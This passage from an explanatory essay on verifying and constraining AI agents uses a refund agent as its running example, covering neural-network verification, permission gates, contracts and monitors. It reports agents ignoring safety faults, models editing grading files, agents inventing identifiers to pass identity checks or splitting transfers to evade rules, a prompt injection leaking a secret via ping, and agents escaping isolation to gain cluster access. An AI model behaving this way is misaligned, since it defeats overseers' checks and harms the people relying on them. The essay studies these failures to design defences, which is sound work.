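With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points for two less capable models. Teams tested the complete program less often and discovered fewer harmful results. When they found a problem, they were less likely to try to fix it, and more often ignored it, explained it away or passed responsibility to another agent. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4, which was no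 longer statistically significant.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Change in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 points |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 points |
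| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A safety lead alone worked better with some models than others, and combining the lead with the written specification worked most reliably.

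On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, at 3 to 17 points. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were versions of Claude, so other models may behave differently, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also classified the agents' behaviour. The improvement from naming a lead is stronger evidence about the cause than the statistical adjustment, because the researchers deliberately changed who was responsible.

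For the refund agent, the shop could assign one module to check the whole case before payment, and the log would show whether it did. The safety lead in the experiment could edit everyone's work, and giving the refund agent a lead with that power would undo much of the separation between its modules. A lead that could stop refunds but not pay them would fit the design better, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test one.

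### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic event logging throughout their lifetime (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so these duties probably don't apply to an ordinary shop's refund agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. As Jing notes, it covers separation of duties and the protection of audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also emphasises traceability and accountability.

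Besanson proposes translating legal duties into rules that software enforces as the agent runs. For human oversight, the gateway could hold certain actions until a named person approves them, with a deadline that depends on how long the action remains reversible. The log would provide evidence that this step ran. Besanson warns that this doesn't certify legal compliance, because the rule may not capture what the regulator meant. The log also can't show whether the person examined the case or simply clicked "approve". Automatic logs can also be incomplete, as in Jing's system, which lost nearly a third of its records before the fix.

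### Why a record is not an explanation

Deng and colleagues describe a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth. Another agent left that film out and included the one below it, so the final answer was five instead of six. The record shows where the mistake happened, but not why the second agent misread the table.

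Asking the agent for its reasons may not help, because its answer is another output of the same network and may have little to do with what produced the mistake. The robot controller that ignored its planned waypoints shows how far a stated plan can differ from what drives a decision.

Changing the input and running the module again is a better test. Suppose the reading module accepted a false claim from a customer who also wrote that the manager had already agreed. The shop could remove the sentence about the manager and run the module many times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If the module now usually rejects the claim, the sentence influenced its decision.

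This test requires the original input and the same version of the model. Jing warns that providers can change the models they host without notice, in which case the shop would be testing a different policy from the one that made the mistake. Even a clear result shows only what influenced the decision, not how the network got from the sentence to its answer.

The gateway's decisions are much easier to explain because its rules are fixed code. Anyone with the code, the recorded price and the approval can repeat the calculation and see why the gateway allowed the refund.

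## Verifying a learned component

Nobody can check a neural network by reading its parameters, the way an auditor can check the gateway by reading its code. For a small network, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that the output stays within set limits for every input in a chosen region. The proof applies only to the parameters the network had when it was verified, so developers have to repeat the verification after retraining.

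### Every input in a region

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

Here X is the region of inputs, f is the network and ψ is the required property of its output. Testing tries one input at a time, so it can't cover a region of continuous values, which contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in X.

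Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a tiny network of this kind outputs a steering command

y = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, and the command must stay between −0.1 and 0.6.

*Bound propagation* carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. The first relu lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. The true range is 0 to 0.5, so these bounds are correct but too wide to prove either limit. The calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x. The first can reach 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5, not 0.

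Better verifiers bound each relu with straight lines in x. On this region relu(2x − 1) ≤ x and relu(x − 0.5) ≥ x − 0.5, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the upper limit. The best lower bound from such lines is −0.25, which still doesn't prove that y stays above −0.1.

*Case splitting* finishes the proof. Both units switch on at x = 0.5, so the verifier treats the two halves separately:

- For x up to 0.5, both units output zero, so y = 0.
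- For x from 0.5 to 1, both units are linear, so y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which runs from 0 to 0.5.

The verifier has to subtract the formulas before it puts in numbers. If it subtracted plain ranges instead, it would still get −0.5 to 1 on the upper half.

A network with n relu units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, because each unit is either on or off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. In practice, good bounds show that many units are always on or always off within the region, so the verifier doesn't need to check both cases for those units.

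### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original version looked up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

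Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that this can't rule out faults between the tested points. They checked ten properties:

- When the other aircraft was directly ahead, none of the 42 networks they checked ever advised that no turn was needed.
- A property about distant, slower aircraft held for 41 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours per network. The verifier ran out of time on the other four.
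- One network gave the wrong advice for an input with a large vertical separation. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
- Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property hadn't allowed for.

The last case was a fault in the specification, and proving a wrongly specified property doesn't show that the network behaves safely. These properties also cover only the network's advice. To prove that aircraft following it won't collide, engineers would need to model how the aircraft move and check the network and the model together over many steps.

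### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 problems (59% of the total) and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

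The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Same class for similar sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
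| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. Other problem sets involved checking whether an output rises when an input rises, and whether predicted power flows stay within a grid's limits.

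A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Transformers are harder partly because they contain nonlinear operations other than ReLU. The solve rates also depend on how the problems were chosen, because the designers left out transformer cases that a simple method could prove.

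They also left out cases where an attack had found a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the set has too few known counterexamples to check whether a tool is reporting false proofs. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect, so its perfect score needs confirming.

A verifier with a bug can approve an unsafe network, so anyone who relies on its proofs has to trust the verifier too. In one competition between verifiers, the winner gave one incorrect answer, while another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require tools to output proofs that other software can check. Verifiers can also be wrong because many assume exact arithmetic,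 while real networks round their results.

### The distance to a language model

A language model with 100 billion parameters would be over 700 times larger than VGGNet16 and over a million times larger than the vision transformers in the competition. Memory is one obstacle to verifying a network that large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's parameters between two graphics processors and got identical bounds with 34% to 39% less peak memory. That helps with somewhat larger networks, but verifying a language model would take far more.

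The property is also hard to state. A designer can easily define the set of images whose pixels differ slightly from a given photo, but no simple range of numbers describes "every message from a customer who doesn't deserve a refund".

The sentence filter in the table avoids part of this problem. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. One version detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw a box around the resulting lists, and the verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the same class. The verifier found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes, although some of these counterexamples may not match any real sentence. A new rewording could also fall outside the box. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the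 numbers.

### Distilling a policy into a tree or program

Developers can also replace the network with something easier to verify. A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of simple questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a tree to imitate a network, a process called distillation. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

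1. Run the network and record its action in each state.
2. Train a tree on these records, giving more weight to states where a wrong action could cost the most.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree and repeat. Keep the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake may reach states the network never visited. The table compares the scores.

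| Task | Network | Tree | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari *Pong* (maximum 21) | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified *Pong* (maximum 250) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (maximum 200) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The tree lost about 4% on the running robot and nothing on the other tasks. But these tasks are simple, and the Atari tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

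For five states in Atari *Pong*, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the state could change before the chosen action might change. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network trained on the same game, the Reluplex verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

In simplified *Pong*, the tree had a perfect score over 50 games, but the verifier found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't make this mistake, so distillation had probably introduced it. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree and proved that the new tree never loses. Finding and fixing the fault this way would have been much harder in a network.

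Developers can also distil a policy into a short program. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes PIRL, which uses a trained network to guide a search through programs written in a simple language. According to Bastani and colleagues, networks outperform the resulting programs even at balancing a pole.

A proof about a decision tree applies to the deployed system only if the tree is what the developers deploy. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verified trees that imitated neural networks but kept using the networks to steer a team of simulated drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, which leaves about four disagreements per drone over a 200-step run.

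The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a collision risk below 1%. Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks to check whether the results carried over, and the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The evidence about the networks therefore comes from simulation rather than from the proof.

### Training a certificate with the policy

A certificate is a function that makes a policy's safety easier to prove. One example is the function h in a control barrier filter, which is difficult to find by hand. Developers can instead train a second network to act as the certificate. A verifier then checks the trained network, so nobody has to trust the training process.

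A safety certificate marks a set of states, like a backup controller's recoverable region, except that the learned policy itself must keep the system inside it. The verifier needs to check only one step ahead, confirming that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the policy's next action from it leads to another marked state.

A *Lyapunov function* V serves the same purpose for stability. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the policy acts away from the target. If V measures how far a drone is from hovering steadily, the drone settles as V falls. A high score doesn't guarantee stability. When Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network and a decision tree to balance a pole, both scored perfectly but neither was stable. They had to train another tree, with a conventional controller as its teacher, before they could prove stability for a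 small region around the upright position.

The competition included 12 safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The designers supplied two versions for each task, one after initial training and one after further tuning, so the tuning may explain why some certificates held and others failed.

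The drone controller in the earlier table also came with a Lyapunov function. The controller's designers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a small network, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the network predicts that drone's motion correctly.

The competition didn't measure how much performance these controllers lost in order to be certified. Image classifiers give some idea of how much training for easier proofs reduces performance. The table shows classifiers whose training tightened the verifier's bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labelled correctly and for which the verifier proved that no pixel change up to the given size would alter the label.

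| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Protecting against changes four times as large cost 26 points of ordinary accuracy.

### Testing when proof is out of reach

For a language model, developers usually have to rely on tests. Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

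p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the refund agent handles 3,000 test cases without a wrong refund, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. One wrong refund would raise that limit to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. To show that it meets the aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, a system would need about three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight.

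Test cases can easily lose their independence. If the shop writes 300 messages and rewords each one ten times, the 3,000 cases may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which would support a limit of only 1%. If the shop retrains the agent after a test reveals a fault, it also needs new test cases, because the agent may have learned the old ones.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a wrong refund. A set of 3,000 random messages has a 74% chance of containing no such message. The failure rate is low for ordinary customers, but a thief who discovers the phrase can use it every time. A proof over a region of inputs would cover the phrase if the region included it.

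### What smaller modules make possible

The developers of ACAS Xu divided its job among 45 specialised networks to make the system faster, but this also made verification easier. With 300 ReLU units each, the networks have at most 45 × 2³⁰⁰ cases between them, whereas a single network with the same 13,500 units could have up to 2¹³⁵⁰⁰. Verifiers never examine that many cases, but they have far fewer to rule out when the networks are smaller.

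Dividing a network also adds a step that chooses which part to use, and that step has to be correct too. For another set of competition problems, about database software, the designers trained one larger network to replace a tree of small ones because verifiers couldn't easily handle the choice between them. A format introduced in 2026 lets designers state properties that involve several networks.

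In the refund agent, the module that reads messages will probably remain a language model that the shop can only test. But the shop could use a small network for the fraud check, with five numbers as input, such as the refund amount and the customer's number of previous refunds. A verifier might then prove that more previous refunds never lower the fraud score, whatever the other four numbers are.

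That proof could easily fail at first. The competition included 50 properties of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all of them. If the proof failed, the shop could retrain the network or replace it with a tree, then run the verifier again. Even a successful proof would not show whether the five numbers were right.

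## Verifying the enforcement layer and the whole system

The shop can test the language model that reads its customers' messages, but it can't prove how the model will behave. It can prove much more about the gateway, which is short, fixed and easy to specify. Most proposals for provably safe agents therefore prove only that a small trusted component blocks every forbidden action, whatever the policy proposes.

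Some agents keep learning after deployment, so they may come to differ from the versions that were tested. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, such learning can't give an agent more authority.

### A gate that learning can't widen

In their design, the operator lists the kinds of effect an agent may cause, such as reading files or changing source code. Anything not on the list is forbidden, for example reading passwords. Before a command c runs, a fixed program predicts which effects it could have, and the gate allows the command only if

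predicted(c) ⊆ granted

The predictor is *sound* if it never misses an effect, meaning actual(c) ⊆ predicted(c). An allowed command then has only effects that the operator granted.

The proof also requires that the learned parts can't write to the list, the predictor or the gate. For a run with n checks, it gives this bound:

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(n) is the chance that the predictor misses an effect at least once in n checks. The other terms are the chance that something bypasses or breaks the gate, and the chance that someone swaps the rules without changing their published hash. Nothing the agent has learned appears on the right-hand side. If an agent completely misunderstands the rules, the gate will refuse more of its commands, but the misunderstanding won't let it do anything more.

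The first term grows with use. If the predictor independently misses a forbidden effect in one command per million, and the agent runs 10,000 commands a day, the chance of at least one miss within a year is 97%.

A list of effects can also cover harmful combinations of steps, such as reading a customer's file and then emailing it to an outsider. Qin and colleagues treat the flow of private data to the outside as a separate effect, which only the combination produces. A gate that checks only the names of the steps would allow both.

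Only an update signed by the operator can add a permission. The agent may give up permissions without a signature, but swapping one for another counts as adding.

### Predicting what a command will do

The sound predictor is the difficult condition to meet. A command can start a program that performs any calculation before it deletes a file or leaves it alone. No predictor can be right about every such program, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A predictor can still be sound if it treats anything it can't analyse as unsafe, but it will then block a lot of useful work.

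Qin and colleagues attacked their own gate with 32 commands that all reached a forbidden file by some disguise, such as a misleading label or a link from another location. They tried four versions of the check:

| What the gate checked | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|
| Names and stated purpose | 24 of 32 |
| Suspicious text in the command | 16 of 32 |
| The file's real location, before the command ran | 8 of 32 |
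| The same, plus each file as the command opened it | 0 of 32 |

The last version largely avoids prediction by checking each effect just before it happens, but it may stop a program halfway. Although every completed step was permitted, the unfinished job can still cause trouble. For example, a shop may have taken back a kettle but not yet refunded the customer.

Qin and colleagues argue that the remaining problem no longer grows with the agent's ability. This is true only if the predictor has no exploitable flaws, because a more capable agent is more likely to find one. The 32 attacks written by the gate's designers can't establish that there are none. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no sound predictor for unrestricted commands.

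They also tested two small language models on code repair, repeatedly telling them that their work was still failing. Without the gate, the models tried to edit the files used to grade their work in 27% and 31% of runs, and in all 12 runs on each model's worst task. With the gate, no forbidden edit went through. On one task, a model found the proper repair in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On the worst tasks, neither model found the proper repair with or without the gate.

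The refund agent needs much less prediction than a coding agent. A call to pay $30 to a given card has one obvious effect, and the gateway can read the amount and the card from the call.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver for this sort of check, as Agent-C does, and blocks any action that contradicts a fixed rule. In a money-transfer test, agents tried to split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones and to change the rules. None succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate transfers, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a second test, the system stopped an agent that tried over twelve rounds to smuggle out company data.

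The security proof assumes that the agent can't act without going through the monitor and can't alter the solver or the rules. Wu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing.

### Contracts between components

A gateway depends on other software, so a proof about it alone says little about the shop's money. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* deals with this by giving each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. For refunds, the contracts might be:

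| Component | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | The recorded price is what the customer paid | Only the checkout system writes prices |
| Gateway | No approved refund exceeds the price | The recorded price is right |
| Payment service | It pays each approved refund once, and nothing else | Nobody else can approve refunds |

The database guarantees what the gateway assumes, so the two contracts fit together. Combined with the payment service's contract, they imply that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, as long as only the checkout system writes prices and only the gateway can approve refunds. The shop still has to check those two assumptions. The first is false if the agent has a tool for editing orders, and the shop can check that without examining the agent's behaviour.

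Contracts can fail when each relies on the other. Suppose the gateway guarantees that there are no double refunds, assuming the payment service rejects them, and the payment service guarantees the same, assuming the gateway does. Both contracts can hold even if neither component checks for double refunds. The usual fix is to prove the guarantees step by step through time. Each guarantee must hold at the start, and each component must keep its guarantee at the next step if the others have kept theirs so far.

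Assumptions can also contradict one another. One document might state that the operator can always revoke the agent's access, while another lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a designer could prove any safety claim from these assumptions. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* uses this example and recommends checking that some possible system satisfies all the assumptions together. That check doesn't show that the real system satisfies them.

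The timing of checks also matters. The paper includes two logic circuits that are each correct when checked, with matching values where they connect. The equation for the combined circuit is still false at every moment, because the two checks happened at different times. Similarly, a shop might confirm on Monday that an account belongs to a customer and pay it on Tuesday, after the account has passed to someone else.

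### Refinement

Contracts describe simple components, but real software has caches, log files and database tables. *Refinement* connects the two. A detailed system refines a simple specification if every step it takes either corresponds to a step the specification allows or changes nothing the specification describes.

Suppose the specification for daily refunds has one number, the total paid, which can only rise and never passes $2,000. The real gateway stores a table of payments. To prove refinement, a developer defines a map from the table to the total, here by adding up the rows, and then shows three things:

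- Every valid table maps to a total between zero and $2,000.
- Every payment the gateway makes maps to a permitted rise in the total.
- Every other operation, such as writing to a log, leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose a bug lets someone enter a payment of −$500. The total would fall, allowing another $500 of refunds. The specification has no step that lowers the total, so the proof fails and reveals the bug. The budget library that accepted negative shares had this kind of bug.

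Refinement covers only what the gateway is permitted to do, so developers have to show separately that it can make the payments the shop requires.

### From local proofs to the whole system

B. Gopinath's *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* combines these ideas in a tree of components, such as a team of agents under a coordinator. The coordinator may itself belong to a larger team. Every component below a coordinator must agree to a joint change, and the change must satisfy the coordinator's rule. A coordinator may also let one component make some changes alone.

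The main theorem needs proofs only about individual positions in the tree:

1. Each component at the bottom keeps its own conditions true and refines its own specification.
2. Each coordinator's rule stays true after every joint change and every change that one component makes alone. The developer proves this using the specifications of the components directly below, without looking at their code.
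3. Each coordinator refines the specification that it presents to the level above.

If all of these hold, the whole tree refines the specification at the top. Once a coordinator and everything below it meet their obligations, the level above can treat them as a single component, so the same argument works for any number of levels. Gopinath checked the theorem in Lean, a programming language with a small kernel that verifies every step of a proof.

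For example, a system might allow only one worker at a time to hold a resource, such as permission to edit a file. Each coordinator prevents the two components below it from both holding the resource. A component may act alone only if it already holds the resource, so acting alone can't create a second holder. The coordinator's rule depends only on whether each component holds the resource, which gives four combinations to check. Checking these four covers trees of every size, including one with 1,024 workers.

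This differs from the chained CaMeL agents, which were individually secure but not secure when combined. No rule governed the requests passed from one agent to another, whereas Gopinath's theorem requires a proof about every such connection.

### Two agents and a budget

Gopinath also applies the theorem to two agents that may spend at most 10 between them. The first has spent 2, and the coordinator lets the second act alone within the shared limit. The second agent may therefore spend 3, which brings the total to 5, but not 9, which would bring it to 11. The first agent has no permission to act alone, so it can't spend more without a joint decision.

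The proof assumes that all spending goes through the coordinator and that the coordinator checks the true total. It makes no assumptions about what either agent wants or proposes.

Gopinath then adds a supervisor who signs only totals of 5 or less. The supervisor signs when the total is 2 and allows the second agent to act alone. That agent spends 6. The new total of 8 is within the budget, so the coordinator lets it through without a new signature, and the supervisor's record still shows 2. Between signatures, the guaranteed limit is 10. If the shop wants the total to stay at 5 or less at all times, it has to put that limit in the coordinator's rule.

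The theorem doesn't guarantee that the supervisor can withdraw the permission either. Withdrawal works only if the supervisor's decision rule accepts it, and Gopinath constructs a supervisor whose rule rejects every change. A component that never agrees can also block all joint work indefinitely.

### Rules that don't say what people meant

A proof can show that a gateway enforces its specification, but not that the specification is right. The shop's rule is that refunds above $50 need approval. Suppose a developer writes the implication backwards:

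approved ⇒ amount > $50

An unapproved refund of $900 satisfies this formula, so a verifier would correctly report that a gateway allowing it meets the specification. The intended formula is amount > $50 ⇒ approved.

Language models make many mistakes when they write formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. It highlights a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output followed the language's grammar 96.1% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training captured the meaning 34.2% of the time.

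These figures are for planning problems, not safety rules, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer results vary widely. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on writing specifications of whole systems in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent software. At best, 26.6% of the specifications were grammatical and 8.6% were correct. By contrast, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect translations of 11 of 15 individual requirements, and recommends that people check complicated implications.

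The tests used different models and languages, but the gap most likely exists because one rule is much easier to translate than a whole system. The refund agent needs only a few rules, so the shop can have a model draft each one and then use a solver to generate examples of refunds that the rule allows. Even someone who can't read the formula could easily spot an unapproved $900 refund among them.

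Some written rules have no obvious formal translation. "Don't share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which may change with the customer and the task. The formal rule should agree with the written one on every decision the agent could face, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can check this directly, because the written rule is ambiguous. Automated comparisons of the two are therefore uncertain, even when the system enforces the formal rule exactly.

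Dantas and colleagues give seven of their review's nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. When they repeated their search to check their selection, they found ten earlier studies that the original search had missed and that all three reviewers would have included.

### Models that don't match the world

The next gap is between the abstraction and the world. A proof that a vehicle can stop in time is still logically valid on a wet road, but it does not apply there because its assumption about the brakes is false. Similarly, the purchasing ledger's arithmetic stayed correct, but its charges were too low once suppliers became less willing to cancel orders.

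Language models can build these abstractions too, with the same risk of error. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5 turned written plans into formal models so that a program could check whether each plan met its requirements. The verdicts scored 96.3% on an accuracy measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms, but nobody verified that the formal models described the plans correctly.

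Designers can monitor some assumptions while the system runs. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends classifying each one as established, violated or unknown. An assumption counts as unknown when the evidence for it is missing or outdated, since a sensor that sends no data doesn't show that the road is dry. Periodic checks may also detect a failure too late if the assumption can fail between a check and an irreversible action.

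The response to a failed assumption needs its own justification. A backup that relies on full braking can't compensate for weakened brakes. If the refund agent's order database stops responding, the gateway can hold refunds until someone confirms the price with the card company. It shouldn't use an old copy of the database, which may contain the same error.

### Code that doesn't match the model

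A correct model can still be implemented with faulty code. A proof about the design of Jing's permission system, for example, would not have revealed the bug that let agents reuse old approvals.

Gopinath's theorem leaves the same gap because it covers only a mathematical description of agents and coordinators. To apply it to a real team, developers would have to prove that messages reach the right component, that the action carried out is the one the coordinator checked, and that the system recovers correctly after a crash. Gopinath proposes building such a system but hasn't yet done so.

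Developers can narrow the gap by proving properties of the code itself. But the processor runs instructions that a compiler produces from the code, and the compiler can introduce errors. If developers prove properties of the compiled instructions instead, they no longer need to trust the compiler, though the proof still depends on a correct description of the processor.

### Actions that avoid the check

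The last gap is a route that bypasses the gate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name over the internet. A planted instruction had the agent put a secret into that name, and the lookup delivered it to the attacker.

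The paper also gives more detail on the OpenAI agents that escaped through a package service. They used the service's shared storage to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated, and they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outside attacker directed them. A proof about the network rule would have been correct but wouldn't have prevented any of this.

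A program can search for such routes if an agent's possible steps form a fixed diagram. Dantas and colleagues report that one tool found that 55% of the 18 agent workflows it examined broke a rule about where a person must approve. The tool can check a diagram of 5,000 steps in under a second. This method doesn't work for agents that plan as they go.

Agents may also look for another way to do something a gate has blocked. In one study in the review, checks stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions in simulated customer service, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Agent-C raised the success rate on similar tasks while enforcing its rules, so checks don't have to reduce useful work. The refund gateway should still take identifiers from the customer's login, not from the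 agent.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, few companies could afford to prove anything about their software. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make such proofs much cheaper. Language models are well suited to writing them because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model.

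In September 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days and writing 13 million lines of Lean (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Gopinath used both Claude and ChatGPT to help with much smaller proofs.

The following month, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and some libraries needed repairs before the proofs could succeed. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

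The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Small test programs pass these inputs to each library. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

This matters for an agent's gateway, which has to read whatever the agent sends. If the library that reads those messages has a memory error, a specially written message could take control of the gateway, and the proof that the gateway enforces its rules would no longer apply. A proof that the library has no such errors rules out this attack.

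EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply only to particular test programs in a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover parts of a library that those programs never use, larger inputs, or programs that do several things at once. Most shops' servers use other processors, which run different compiled code. A proof that a library never crashes also doesn't show that its answers are right, so a gateway could run without crashing and still compare each refund with the wrong price.

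A reliable checker removes the need to read 180 million lines of proof, which nobody could do, but people still have to read the statement that each proof establishes. If a language model writes both the statement and the proof, it can end up proving something true but useless, such as the backwards rule about approval. Getting the specification right therefore matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Easier proofs also won't reveal a route around the gate that the specification leaves out.

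### What each structure can guarantee

The table lists what designers can prove about each structure, what they can learn only from tests, and what they have to assume.

| Structure | Can be proved | Can only be tested | Must be assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules | Untrusted text can't add steps to a plan, even across a tree of agents, if requests carry provenance | Whether the reading module reports messages correctly | The labels for trusted sources are right |
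| Hierarchy | A minimum success rate for the whole task, given the rate for each sub-policy | Those success rates | The system can tell when a subtask is complete |
| Shields | Every policy stays in the safe set or within its violation budget | How much useful work the shield prevents | The abstraction includes everything the environment can do |
| Backup controllers and filters | The system stays where the backup can keep it safe | How often takeovers are unnecessary | Sensor errors and disturbances stay within stated limits |
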